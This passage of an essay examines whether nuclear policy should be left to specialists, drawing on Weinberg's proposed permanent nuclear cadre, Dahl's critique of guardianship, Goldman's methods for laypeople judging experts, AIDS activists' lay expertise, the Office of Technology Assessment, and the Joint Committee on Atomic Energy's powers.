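Weinberg's case depended mainly on scale. A 1975 study led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT had put the chance of a serious meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. At that rate, 100 reactors would have one meltdown every 200 years, but Weinberg was thinking of a world with 10,000 reactors, which would have one every two years. He doubted that the public would put up with that, even if the accidents did little harm and happened in other countries, because "TV converts an accident anywhere into an accident everywhere".

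### A hundred sites and 200,000 people

In *Outline for An Acceptable Nuclear Future* (1978), Weinberg envisioned 1,000 large breeders in the United States, on about 100 sites that would each hold ten reactors and their chemical plants. Each site would cover 40 square miles. With another 1,000 square miles for waste, the whole system would take up 5,000 square miles. The country already had about 100 nuclear sites in use, under construction or planned, and a colleague had estimated that 80 of them could grow to this size. The country would therefore have about ten times as many reactors on roughly the same number of sites.

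About 200,000 people would run the plants, or some 2,000 per site. Weinberg had seen at Oak Ridge how an isolated nuclear town develops its own professional pride. Staff at a large site would also remember past mistakes, so a mishap on one reactor would be less likely to recur on the one next door five years later. In 1979, 27 of the 41 American utilities with nuclear plants had only one reactor each and could not learn from one reactor to the next. He wanted to hand the reactors to large organizations that only generated nuclear electricity.

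Weinberg also wanted to raise the status of the staff. He pointed out that a pilot who flew a Boeing 747 across the Atlantic earned about $100,000 a year, half as much as the president of the airline. The superintendent of a nuclear plant earned about $40,000, a fifth of the president's pay. Both the pilot and the superintendent were directly responsible for many lives. He admitted that running a reactor was mostly very boring, and thought that money, standing in the community and shorter hours were the least one could offer good people to do it.

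Weinberg proposed the permanent guard for the breeder reactors that would come later, and very little of his proposal applied to the reactors that existed in 1978. He expected those to use up the affordable uranium within several decades, probably without a serious meltdown, though about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island melted the following year. He thought ordinary improvements in safety and training would be enough for these existing reactors.

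### Questions that the guard cannot answer

In 1972 Weinberg also published "Science and Trans-Science" in the journal *Minerva*. He called a question "trans-scientific" if it can be stated in scientific terms but science cannot answer it. His main example was the effect of very small doses of radiation.

Experiments at high doses had shown that about 30 roentgens of X-rays doubles the rate of new mutations in mice. Official limits allowed members of the public about 150 millirems a year, which for X-rays is about 0.15 roentgens. If the effect is proportional to the dose, that amount should raise the mutation rate in mice by 0.15/30, or 0.5 percent. Testing this directly at the usual 95 percent confidence level would take about 8 billion mice. Even at 60 percent confidence, it would take 195 million.

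A rough calculation shows why the number is so large. Suppose a fraction p of unexposed mice have a detectable new mutation, and radiation raises this by a fraction f. In two groups of n mice, the exposed group should have about npf extra mutants, but chance alone will make the groups differ by around √(2np). For the extra mutants to be z times this chance difference, n has to be about 2z²/(pf²). Because f is squared, a tenth of the dose takes a hundred times as many mice. If one unexposed mouse in 18,000 has a detectable mutation, f is 0.005 and z is 1.645 (the value for 95 percent confidence that the rate has gone up), the two groups together need just under 8 billion mice.

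The formula also suggests that the question may eventually be answerable. In 1972, geneticists could look for mutations in only a handful of genes. Whole-genome sequencing now finds about 20 new mutations in a single mouse, which by the same formula reduces the number of mice needed to tens of thousands. Such an experiment would be huge but not absurd, though it still could not determine how many extra mutations are acceptable.

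Weinberg gave the chance of a reactor accident as another example. To measure it directly, someone would have to run perhaps 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years and count the failures. Engineers can only estimate it, by listing the ways a plant might fail and multiplying probabilities. Rasmussen thought his figure might be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. As far as Weinberg could tell, Rasmussen's study had not considered the sequence of events at Three Mile Island.

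These examples limit what the guard may decide alone. Weinberg was content to let scientists settle scientific questions among themselves. On trans-scientific ones he thought their main duty was to say where the science stopped, after which other people had a right to take part. He applied this to the bargain itself, writing in the 1972 *Science* article that nuclear people could help to make the choice but could not dictate it. (The political scientist Robert Dahl later argued more generally that expert knowledge gives nobody a right to rule.)

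In a passage quoted in The Scientist's *Scientists and Education*, Weinberg complained that any unlikely accident began to seem plausible once people discussed it in public, and that American reactors were therefore "loaded down with safety system after safety system". The Scientist adds that he still made a point of praising the American habit of open debate.

Kneese used the idea against the nuclear establishment. He agreed with Weinberg that whether the benefits of nuclear power were worth the hazards was a trans-scientific question, and concluded that specialists, himself included, could not legitimately answer it. He wanted Congress to vote on it after hearings before a committee with broad responsibilities, and said technical or specialized committees would be unsuitable. That ruled out the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, though he did not name it.

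Weinberg's guard would run the plants, while the public decided whether to have them and how much risk to accept. In practice these roles are hard to separate. A superintendent who keeps a reactor running over the weekend with a doubtful valve is judging whether a very small risk is acceptable, and no one outside will hear of it unless something goes wrong.

### Who would watch the guard?

The cadre would have been in a stronger position than any of the party leaders Michels described. It would have lived in its own towns and learned the work at its own sites. If it had threatened to resign, the country could not have let it go, because, as Weinberg wrote, "One can never simply abandon a nuclear plant". Individual members would have been easier to replace, since a large site would have had plenty of others trained to fill a vacancy. Weber made a similar point about officials, who can be replaced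 one at a time but not all together.

As a check, Weinberg would have inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency live at the sites, where they would know the place well enough to notice things that a visitor would miss. Their job was to catch anyone diverting plutonium to weapons, not to look for poor maintenance. Weinberg could not decide whether the operators should be public or private. A public body might put safety ahead of cost, but he suspected that public authorities were harder to regulate.

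Weinberg also suggested teaching everyone within five miles of a reactor about radiation, and perhaps putting a detector in each house. This would have let ordinary people check for themselves whether radiation had escaped, but not whether the plant had been safe beforehand. His proposals included no protection for a member of the cadre who disagreed with the others, although he had himself clashed with the AEC over safety before he lost his post at Oak Ridge.

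Outsiders had already shown that they could be useful. The AEC had chosen a salt mine at Lyons, Kansas, as an experimental store for its most dangerous waste, after Oak Ridge had run tests there. Kneese reports that oil companies had drilled the area full of holes, and that other miners had pumped in water to dissolve the salt and left an unknown amount of water behind. The Kansas Geological Survey, a state body outside the nuclear program, raised deeper doubts about how the rock would behave, drawing on its geologists' knowledge of Kansas rather than any expertise in running reactors.

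Critics also worried about civil liberties. Weinberg accepted that the sites would probably need security similar to what they had during the war, and that this meant gaining order "at the expense of freedom". He replied that the loss would affect only 200,000 people in 5,000 square miles. But guarding against theft also requires measures outside the sites. In a 1975 law review article, "Policing Plutonium", Russell Ayres argued that the authorities would want to watch possible thieves before any theft, and would search very widely if any plutonium went missing. Putting the plants on a few sites makes theft less likely, but it does not change how the police would respond to one.

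### How long is permanent?

Kneese's bluntest objection was that no government had ever lasted for more than an instant compared with the time plutonium takes to decay. Weinberg partly agreed in *Beyond the Technological Fix* (1978), where he said that nuclear energy needed "a sort of immortality", that nobody could guarantee it, and that Hitler's thousand-year Reich had collapsed in about a decade. But he was encouraged that European universities and cathedrals and Asian temples had survived for centuries. He thought they had lasted partly because each was tied to a particular place that people revered. He therefore wanted the country to dedicate its nuclear sites permanently, rather like national parks.

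Weinberg's favourite example was the Dutch dikes, which a body of dedicated professionals had maintained for about 1,000 years. Kneese had already rejected that comparison, arguing that when the North Sea broke through the dikes in the 1950s, it destroyed property but killed nobody. In fact, the 1953 flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands, so his example was stronger than he knew. The flood also helps Weinberg's case a little, because the Dutch repaired the dikes and built better defences, which shows that an institution can survive a bad failure. Whether a nuclear guard could do the same would depend on how bad the failure was.

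They also disagreed about how long the waste would be dangerous. Weinberg said about 1,000 years and Kneese said at least 200,000, partly because they were measuring different things. Weinberg's figure was the time until the waste would be no more hazardous than the uranium ore it came from, and it holds only if chemical plants first remove nearly all the plutonium. Kneese's figure was how long people would have to keep the waste away from living things.

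Weinberg's better reply was that buried waste may not need guards at all. At Oklo in Gabon, natural deposits of uranium once ran as reactors for about 500,000 years, and essentially all the plutonium they made stayed where it was, unattended, for nearly 2 billion years. If engineers can find rock as good as that, it can contain the waste with little human help. The permanent guard is then needed only while people keep running reactors, and the promise to remote generations becomes much smaller.

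Weinberg was less convincing when he argued that many objections, especially those about waste, become "nonproblems" once one accepts a premise his critics doubted: that the nuclear system is permanent and there will always be people who understand radioactivity.

### Reactors that need less guarding

In the 1995 sequel, Weinberg asked whether each side had kept its part of the bargain. At the start of 1990 the world had 426 reactors, most of them economically successful. Breeders had worked too, and the French Phénix produced 1.13 new atoms of plutonium for each one it burned. But they cost too much to build. Weinberg calculated that uranium would have to cost more than $500 a kilogram before breeders could compete, and the actual price was about $15. Breeders were never built in large numbers, so society had no need to pay for permanent institutions to look after them.

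By then Weinberg had also looked for ways to make reactors less demanding. After Three Mile Island he asked whether some types might be inherently safer than the usual pressurized-water reactor, which engineers had first designed to fit inside a submarine. In 1984 he and Irving Spiewak took up the question in a *Science* article, "Inherently Safe Reactors and a Second Nuclear Era". They discussed a Swedish design in which the reactor sat in a large pool of water containing boron, which stops the chain reaction. If the pumps failed, the pool water would flow into the core on its own, shut it down and keep it cool for days. Another design used a small, gas-cooled core with fuel that could withstand great heat. Even if all cooling stopped, heat would escape through the walls fast enough to keep the fuel intact.

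Nobody built the Swedish reactor, but China has built a plant of the gas-cooled kind at Shidaowan. In 2023 engineers cut off the active cooling to each of its two reactors while it was running, and both cooled down by themselves.

A test like that gives outsiders direct evidence of a reactor's safety, which a better-paid cadre cannot. To trust a cadre, people have to judge its training and character over many years, mostly from a distance. Anyone who can read a thermometer can follow what happens when engineers switch off the cooling, provided the operators let them watch. Specialists still have to confirm that the next plant matches the one tested and that the test covered the accidents that matter. Safer reactors also don't stop people from stealing plutonium, so somebody would still have to guard it.

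## The case that non-experts can judge experts

Weinberg left it to the public to decide how much nuclear risk to accept. Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, argued in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) that specialists should not take over that decision. He rejected what he called guardianship, the idea that a small group with superior knowledge and virtue should govern everyone else, which dates back to Plato. *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl, 1985), a lecture in Chile drawn from the book, concedes that nuclear weapons are probably the best case for guardianship, because few subjects are so complicated and none could harm so many people.

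The problem had troubled him for decades. Arms Control Wonk (2016) quotes a 1953 essay in which he called it "scarcely debatable" that democratic politics did not work effectively for atomic energy policy.

### Risks that no expert can weigh for other people

A government with nuclear weapons has to decide whether it may threaten nuclear war to prevent one, which targets it may aim at, and when surrender would be better than fighting on. Knowing how a warhead works helps very little with these decisions. Dahl thought that nuclear planners' training gave them no special moral ability and might even weaken the ability they had.

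Specialists could reply that they at least understand the risks. To test this, Dahl compares two strategies. The first gives a good chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely, but a war would kill almost every American. The second gives a much smaller chance of avoiding war, but the war would kill about a quarter of the population. Dahl gives no probabilities, but if the chance of war were 5 percent under the first strategy and 20 percent under the second, the average loss would be 5 percent of the population under both (0.05 × 100 and 0.20 × 25). A specialist may be able to judge whether those probabilities are right. But some people would accept almost anything to avoid a small chance of losing everybody, while others would mainly want to avoid a war, and physics can't show that either group is mistaken.

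Specialists are not especially consistent about risk either. Dahl cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One program would save 200 for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people chose the first. When the researchers described the same programs in different words, most chose the second. Sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones.

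Planners also rely on nontechnical assumptions. For example, when the United States decided to fit its missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target, critics objected, largely from common sense, that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, which made arms control harder, and by the time of the lecture the Pentagon was suggesting that both countries return to one warhead per missile. A single case chosen with hindsight does not show that common sense is usually more reliable than planners' judgment. But Dahl also cites a review of forecasting studies, which found that in many fields experts predict little or no better than laypeople.

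Dahl accepted that good decisions need technical knowledge and that most people cannot be expected to have it. He did not object to lending experts authority that voters can take back, but he rejected giving it away permanently. By that standard, a body made up entirely of specialists is acceptable if outsiders can correct or remove it, and to do that they must be able to tell when it has done badly. Dahl's argument settles who should decide how much risk to run, but not how a layperson can find out what the risk is when specialists disagree.

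### How a novice might choose between two engineers

The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind, because the layperson does not have the expert's reasons. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replied that a novice can still be justified in thinking that one expert has better reasons than another. He listed five kinds of evidence for this: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, ratings and credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

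Suppose a nuclear plant wants to restart after repairs, and two engineers disagree about its emergency cooling system, which is meant to flood the core with water if a main pipe breaks. Novak, who works for the plant's owner, says the water will arrive in time. Price, who teaches at a university, says steam will hold it back long enough to damage the fuel. A county commissioner who used to teach history has to decide which engineer to believe before voting on a new evacuation plan.

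She can start with their arguments. Most of their claims will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that she can't tell whether they are true. But she can notice if Price answers every point Novak makes, while Novak never explains why his computer model leaves out the steam. Goldman treats this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that Price knows more. A quick, smooth manner is a much poorer sign, because witnesses can learn it from a coach. Some statements are also easy to check. If Novak says that engineers tested the system at full size, but the test report describes a model three feet high, she can find the error by reading the report.

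Next she can count the engineers on each side. Suppose 12, including Novak, think the system will work and three, including Price, think it will not. Goldman uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, to show that the count means little unless the engineers formed their opinions at least partly independently. Suppose each engineer is right 80 percent of the time. Novak is then four times as likely to say the system will work if it will as if it won't (0.8 divided by 0.2), so his opinion turns even odds into 4 to 1. A second engineer who reached the same opinion independently would raise the odds to 16 to 1. But an engineer who simply trusts Novak would agree with him whether he was right or wrong, so that agreement does not change the odds.

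If all 11 of Novak's supporters relied on his computer run, the odds in his favour stay at 4 to 1. If Price and his two allies each made their own calculation, the odds in their favour are 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. Combining the two gives odds of 16 to 1 that the system will fail, even though 12 of the 15 engineers say it will work.

Credentials are another form of the same evidence. A degree or a licence mostly means that established people in the field were satisfied that the holder had learned their methods and accepted their basic facts. Credentials would help the commissioner dismiss a crank, but probably not choose between two engineers with doctorates.

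She can find out about the experts' interests more easily. Novak's employer loses money every day the plant is shut. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38 percent of reports funded by nonprofit organizations and 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. Some of the gap may come from companies choosing to study their more promising drugs. She should also ask whether Price earns fees from opponents of the plant. It is much harder to notice a bias that a whole field shares, such as a habit of overstating results to attract funding.

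Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence for judging experts. Few people today can say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and check. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something, even if nobody else can follow the method. The commissioner can ask whether Price or Novak was better at predicting earlier test results or valve failures. But with luck, the emergency cooling system will never be used in a real accident, so neither engineer has a record of predicting how it would perform in one, which is the question that matters most.

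Now suppose that Novak and Price, and everyone they cite, work for the plant's owner. Agreement among them is worth much less, because they share the same files and computer programs and may have learned not to contradict the boss. Ratings are also worth less, since the employer decides whom to promote. Both engineers have the same financial interest, so comparing their interests no longer helps her choose between them. Their arguments and track records could still help, but only if the employer lets them argue in public and publishes their old predictions. But if Price openly criticized the system while working for the owner, his opinion would deserve extra weight, because he would be risking his job.

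Goldman called his conclusion "a cause for neither elation nor gloom". That may be slightly too optimistic, because using even these kinds of evidence well can take training. A history teacher may not be able to tell whether Novak has answered the point about steam or only seemed to, and she may not know which engineers share a computer program.

### Talking physics without doing it

People who cannot do specialist work may still understand it much better than the commissioner. In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, describe what they call interactional expertise, the ability to understand a field and discuss it competently without being able to practise it. People acquire it through long conversation with specialists. Collins and Evans contrast it with contributory expertise, the ability to do the work. They think that peer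 reviewers and managers of technical projects often depend on interactional expertise.

Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006) tested for interactional expertise with an imitation game, in which a judge who belongs to a group puts written questions to a member and to someone pretending to be one. In *Experiments with interactional expertise*, they reported that people who had been immersed in a group's talk did as well as full members, while people who had not did worse. Colour-blind people, for example, could pass as people with normal colour vision because they had spent their whole lives among people who talked about colour, as Collins explained in Scientific American's *Scientists Know Better Than You*.

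Collins then tried the game on himself. In 1972 he had begun interviewing physicists who searched for gravitational waves (tiny ripples in space produced by events such as colliding stars). From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he went to nearly all their conferences and spent more time with them than with other sociologists. He could not do their calculations or help build their instruments. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) recounts that a physicist set seven technical questions, which Collins and another gravitational-wave physicist answered by email. Nine more physicists in the field read the anonymous answers and tried to pick out the sociologist. Seven said they could not tell, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

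UPI's *Faking it for physicists* (2006) reported that he had "fooled" the judges, but he insisted it was no hoax, because he had understood the questions. The seven judges who could not decide are better evidence for this than the two who chose wrongly, since two people guessing would both be wrong a quarter of the time. The test also compared him with only one physicist.

A second test, in 2015, involved more people. A physics professor set eight new questions, including what would happen to a detector if its laser were ten times as powerful. Collins and eight other people answered them. Several groups of markers, who didn't know who had written each answer, scored it from one to four, for a maximum total of 32.

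| Who answered | Average total from four gravitational-wave physicists | From two social scientists who knew Collins' work | From two other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins' work | 17 | 20 | 19 |

The groups were tiny, so small differences mean nothing. But the astronomers and astrophysicists, who worked in the same department as the gravitational-wave physicists, did only slightly better than the social scientists. Good training in a neighbouring subject was no substitute for contact with this one. The results in the last column count against the county commissioner's ability to judge experts. The two social scientists with no background in the subject gave everyone much the same mark and put Collins slightly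 ahead of the real physicists. However, they saw only written answers, while a novice might also use debate, financial interests or track records.

Collins acknowledged that the skill is hard to keep. He marked the answers too, and thought the physicists had given the wrong reason for building a detector underground. Their understanding had changed over the previous decade, while he had been seeing less of them. He could fill gaps like that with a phone call, but it was harder to keep up with whom to take seriously. When the first real signal arrived in September 2015, he knew only about 20 of the 45 people whose emails he saved from the first two days. He reckoned he would have known about 40 a few years earlier.

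The case of the physicist Joseph Weber shows how much this sort of knowledge matters. In 1996 Weber published a paper claiming to link his earlier detections of gravitational waves with bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked around and found that he was the only person who had read it. Weber's reputation had fallen so far that other physicists ignored the paper, though it looked respectable to an outsider. In 1992 Weber had written to members of Congress to say that the new detectors were a waste of money. Those detectors found the waves in 2015. Collins could see no way for an outside decision-maker to judge such a claim except by relying on the mainstream scientific institutions. That is sensible for gravitational waves, but it doesn't help someone whose job is to check the mainstream institution.

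Collins and Evans also admit that their boldest claim is hard to prove. They claim that someone who has only talked with specialists can discuss a field exactly as well as the specialists can. To prove this, researchers would have to show that a person who passed the test had learned only from talk, and that a person who failed had had every chance to learn. Collins himself could learn only because the physicists let him in. He picked up much of his physics over coffee and lunch, and came to like both the physicists and their project, which would put anyone meant to check their work in a slightly uncomfortable position.

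### The patients who learned trial design

People with AIDS and their friends had a stronger reason than Collins to learn a science, and they used what they learned to change it. In *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, Epstein (1995) studied the American activists who challenged the design of clinical trials, the experiments that test whether drugs are safe and effective. In 1986 John James, a former computer programmer who edited the newsletter *AIDS Treatment News*, warned patients that relying only on official institutions for information was "a form of group suicide".

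Many of the AIDS activists started with no scientific training. Mark Harrington, who became a leader of the treatment committee of the protest group ACT UP in New York, had studied German art and film and was writing film scripts. He stayed up one night listing the words he did not understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other members. In San Francisco, Brenda Lein took home a foot-high stack of papers about a single drug and understood none of it. After about ten readings, she decided that medicine was a subculture with its own slang, like surfing. Activists often started with the plan for a particular trial and then learned the biology they needed to understand it.

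Researchers noticed the improvement. The virologist Douglas Richman told Epstein that Harrington's first talk to researchers was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it. But he said Harrington later became a "very sophisticated important contributor". Anthony Fauci, who ran the government institute responsible for the trials, thought some activists had no idea what they were talking about and others were brilliant, more so than some of the scientists.

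Their main complaint was about who could join a trial. To get clean data, researchers excluded people who had taken certain other drugs. Terry Sutton, who was at risk of going blind from an infection, could not join a trial of a drug that might have saved his sight, because he had already tried a different one. His roommate was putting off treatment to stay eligible for a better trial later. Other patients lied to get into trials or secretly took other medicines during them, so the strict rules were spoiling some of the data they were supposed to protect.

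Some researchers had made this criticism before the activists did. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, an authority on clinical trials at Yale, described a dispute between researchers who wanted "fastidious" trials with very similar patients and those who preferred "pragmatic" trials that resembled ordinary medical practice. James read about it in a book on medical ethics and explained it in his newsletter. The activists took the pragmatic side, which gave them statisticians and doctors who could vouch for their arguments. Trials began to admit a wider range of patients and to let them take other medicines. Epstein also credits the activists with helping to change the official definition of AIDS to include conditions that affect women.

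Activists got onto the committees within about four years of James' warning. Harrington (1993), in *The Crisis in Clinical AIDS Research*, recalls that they first attended a meeting of the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, the government's network for testing AIDS drugs, in November 1989, and were not made welcome. According to *ACTG Highlights*, the network set up a formal body for patients in January 1990. After "many months of struggle", activists and people with HIV had a vote on every committee.

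Competence was only part of the reason the activists gained influence. More than 1,000 people demonstrated at the National Institutes of Health in May 1990. In Anderson's *Demonstrating Discontent, May 21, 1990*, the activist Peter Staley says the protest showed officials how much the goal mattered. Researchers also needed patients to volunteer for trials and follow the rules, which gave activists bargaining power. People who live near a reactor have no such power over its engineers. The leading activists were also mostly white, middle-class, well-educated men, with more money and better connections than most patients.

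The change also divided activists. A study of ACT UP in New York described a split between "lay expert" activists, who could argue with researchers, and "lay lay" activists, who could not. As the lay experts learned more, some of them moved towards the fastidious view of trials they had originally attacked. Others accused them of losing touch with patients. One of the lay experts told Epstein, "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists." These tensions contributed to splits in several cities.

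Michels described a similar change in socialist deputies, who grew away from the members while learning their job. Epstein (1996) says in *Impure Science* that the culture of experts transforms the laypeople who engage with it, but he found little or no evidence that researchers had bought off or tamed the activists in any fundamental way. The new experts were also easier to challenge than Michels' deputies, because they had handed out the glossary. Newsletters explained the disputes to anyone who wanted to follow them, and a patient who thought Harrington was wrong could read the same trial plans. But the activists' seats did not fix everything, and Harrington wrote in 1993 that many of their first criticisms of the trials still applied.

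### Experts who worked for Congress

A legislature can hire experts instead of training its members. In 1972 the US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to study technical questions for its committees. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, governed it. By the early 1990s the OTA had about 140 permanent staff, including scientists, engineers, lawyers and economists, and cost about $22 million a year.

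When a congressional committee asked for a study, the Office of Technology Assessment usually took a year or two to complete it. For each study it set up a panel of outsiders from universities, companies and campaign groups, chosen partly because they disagreed. The panel criticized the drafts but did not have to approve the result. This resembled the old councils Weber described, in which princes let experts argue in front of them. The published report normally set out several policies and their likely effects without recommending one, which left the choice of values to elected politicians, as Dahl would have wanted.

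OTA could also challenge the government's experts on secret subjects, up to a point. In the 1980s it studied the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a defence against nuclear missiles. Its 1988 report warned of a significant chance that the system's software would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a war. The staff had seen classified material, but the Defense Department would not clear some chapters. OTA published the report without them, so the public got only part of its argument. Members of Congress who wanted to check that argument were still better off than before.

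Republicans won control of Congress in November 1994 and wanted to show they would cut their own budget first. They stopped OTA's funding, and it closed on September 29, 1995, after producing about 750 reports. Critics said its studies often arrived too late for the votes they were meant to inform, and that other institutions could do the same work. Some conservatives also remembered the reports on missile defence. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it again.

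Congress has preferred to build up another agency rather than bring back the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, began trying out technology assessments in 2002 and set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. That year a House committee proposed $6 million to revive OTA, but the final budget left it out. OTA's history suggests that a legislature can get independent technical advice fairly cheaply. But the members of Congress who most needed to hear unwelcome findings also controlled OTA's budget, and its staff had no protection from them.

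### Subjects without rivals, open files or time

A defender of closed bodies could accept all this evidence and still say it comes from the easier cases. The county commissioner had Price to argue with Novak. The AIDS activists could read the trial plans and had allies among doctors who already disagreed with the researchers. OTA could fill its panels from outside the government. All of them had months or years to work.

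Nuclear weapons in 1950 offered very little of this. Almost everyone who understood how American bombs functioned worked for the government or its contractors. The evidence was secret, and nobody could settle an argument about how a nuclear war would go by waiting to see. Dahl himself noted that nuclear planners' mistakes tend to stay hidden from the public, perhaps until it is too late. Someone like Collins could not have learned the subject over lunch, because the people at the table would have broken the law by discussing their work.

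This is a serious objection, but governments create much of the problem, because they decide how many employers there are and what to keep secret. In 1952 the AEC opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, which gave the scientists at Los Alamos a competitor. The AEC still funded both laboratories, and only people with clearances could hear their arguments, but a member of Congress with a clearance could now question two sets of designers. Secrecy can also leave the experts themselves worse informed. The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* argues that secrecy makes it harder for people to learn from past nuclear accidents.

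Lack of time is harder to remedy. Operators must respond to an overheating reactor core long before an OTA panel could finish a two-year study. Outsiders can still check the operators' training and emergency plans beforehand and study the records afterwards. That may be enough for a pump failure, but it is much less reassuring for a nuclear war or any other accident that might leave nobody able to hold an inquiry.

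## How the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy kept nuclear policy to itself

Congress gave the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy its own experts and almost complete control of nuclear policy 26 years before it set up the Office of Technology Assessment. Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal studied the committee's first 15 years and concluded in 1961 that it was probably the most powerful committee in the history of Congress. The Congressional Research Service drew heavily on their study in 2004, after the 9/11 Commission suggested the committee as a model for overseeing the intelligence agencies.

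During the Second World War, officials hid the cost of the atomic bomb project in the budgets of several agencies, and only four members of Congress, the chairmen of the Appropriations and Military Affairs committees in each house, reviewed the requests. Green and Rosenthal suggested that this arrangement's success in keeping the secret may have influenced the drafters of the 1946 act, which created the joint committee. That is a guess, since the legislative record does not show where the idea for the committee came from.

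Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed a joint committee in September 1945, a month after Hiroshima, but the House did not act on it. When the Senate then set up a temporary committee, Vandenberg argued for keeping it small. He said that a large committee would scatter responsibility and that the military would more readily trust a small one with secrets, and neither reason depended on the difficulty of the physics.

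Congress barely discussed the permanent committee before creating it. The Senate debated patents and commercial uses, and the House worried about private enterprise and whether the AEC could keep secrets. Representative Clare Boothe Luce said that many members disliked the "vast dictatorial domestic powers" the bill gave the AEC's five commissioners but feared for national security without it. Their unease probably made them more inclined to favor a strong committee to watch the commissioners.

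### The committee's legal powers

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the committee had nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five members from each chamber could belong to the same party. Every bill that dealt mainly with the AEC or atomic energy had to go to the committee. It was the only permanent joint committee in modern times that could handle legislation. The AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed", and it could subpoena witnesses and documents and borrow staff from government departments.

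In 1951 Congress gave the committee a chance to stop decisions before they took effect. The AEC had to submit any plan to exchange Restricted Data with another country to the committee and wait 30 days while Congress was in session. Congress later added similar waits for other decisions, including long-term electricity contracts and the price the government guaranteed for plutonium. The committee could waive many of these waits if it liked the plan. From 1958, military agreements with allies had to wait 60 days, during which Congress could cancel them by a resolution that did not need the president's signature, a kind of veto the Supreme Court struck down in 1983. The committee rarely had to go that far, because the AEC usually gave way when threatened.

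Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the Defense Department also had to keep the committee informed, and every other agency had to give it any atomic information it asked for. The Eisenhower Foundation describes a memo warning President Eisenhower that parts of the bill would increase the committee's scrutiny of executive decisions. The Bureau of the Budget disliked some provisions but recommended that he approve the bill.

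The 1954 act also let the committee classify information it produced. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1974) later listed its precautions, including vaults, soundproofing, FBI checks on its staff and an armed guard over its offices. It aimed to be at least as careful as the executive branch. Other members of Congress therefore faced restrictions on both the AEC's files and the committee's.

### One bill for both houses

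Members could join the Joint Committee without giving up any other committee seat and could stay indefinitely. The same five men held the Senate Democrats' seats from January 1955 to the end of 1970, and 11 of the 18 members who served in 1961 were still there in 1969.

Normally, a House committee and a Senate committee each write a bill, and other members can choose between them where they differ. On atomic energy, the Joint Committee wrote a single bill for both houses. Its leaders introduced the administration's request, and the committee held hearings, rewrote it, and sent identical versions to the House and Senate. Approval required only a simple majority of the 18 members, so in theory nine representatives and one senator could have approved the bill that went to the Senate.

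Craig Hosmer, a California Republican on the committee, explained in 1960 that its members made every effort to write reports they could all accept, and published separate views only on fairly fundamental disagreements. This made the committee more effective, but it also kept other members of Congress from seeing arguments that might have helped them form an opinion.

When the House and Senate pass different versions of a bill, they normally appoint members from each to a conference that settles the text. Between 1958 and 1977, only four of the AEC's annual authorization bills needed a conference, the last of them for fiscal year 1963. Even then, the conferees came from the Joint Committee, so when a senator amended one of its bills on the floor, the committee's own members decided the final wording.

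Green and Rosenthal found that relatively few members of Congress knew much about the atomic energy program or had a strong interest in it. Members were somewhat more inclined to trust the Joint Committee's judgment than that of other committees. When the committee was largely united, Congress almost always followed it, even if the administration was strongly opposed. Many important questions never reached a debate because the committee and the executive had already negotiated an answer.

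### Politicians, not physicists

The committee's control of nuclear policy is harder to justify because its 18 members were politicians, no better able to understand the subject than the other 500 or so members of Congress. Melvin Price, who joined in 1946 and later became chairman, was a former sports writer, according to Power Magazine's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 3*. Of the earlier chairmen, Carl Durham had been a pharmacist and Chet Holifield had sold men's clothes.

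Like the committee, the agency it oversaw was run mostly by laymen. Of the first five commissioners, only Robert Bacher was a scientist, according to *Controlling the Atom*, a history of early nuclear regulation (Mazuzan and Walker 1984). The others were a businessman, an investment banker, a newspaper editor and David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company. Both the committee and the commissioners relied on people with more technical knowledge.

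Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy differed from their colleagues in having an unusually large staff and access to the files, neither of which required a talent for physics. A lack of specialist training therefore cannot explain why other politicians were kept out. Congress could have given another committee the same help, and Stuart Symington learned in 1971 how much a politician could find out by being appointed to this one.

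Members could become experts through the job, as the socialist deputies Michels described did. By 1961 Holifield had spent 15 years hearing testimony about reactors and bombs, and he must have known far more than a new congressman. His expertise made him harder to replace, but he could not have built it without a seat on the committee, because much of it came from closed hearings and from documents that colleagues outside the committee could not see.

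Secrecy fits the evidence better than technical difficulty as an explanation for the committee's control of nuclear policy, though it doesn't explain everything. Most of the AEC's work was secret until 1954, when Congress opened nuclear power to private companies. After that, the committee held many public hearings on civilian subjects. Its 1957 hearings on radioactive fallout filled 2,216 printed pages, which any member of Congress could read. If secrecy had been the only barrier, other committees should soon have begun competing with the Joint Committee on civilian nuclear power, but they did very little of this before the 1970s.

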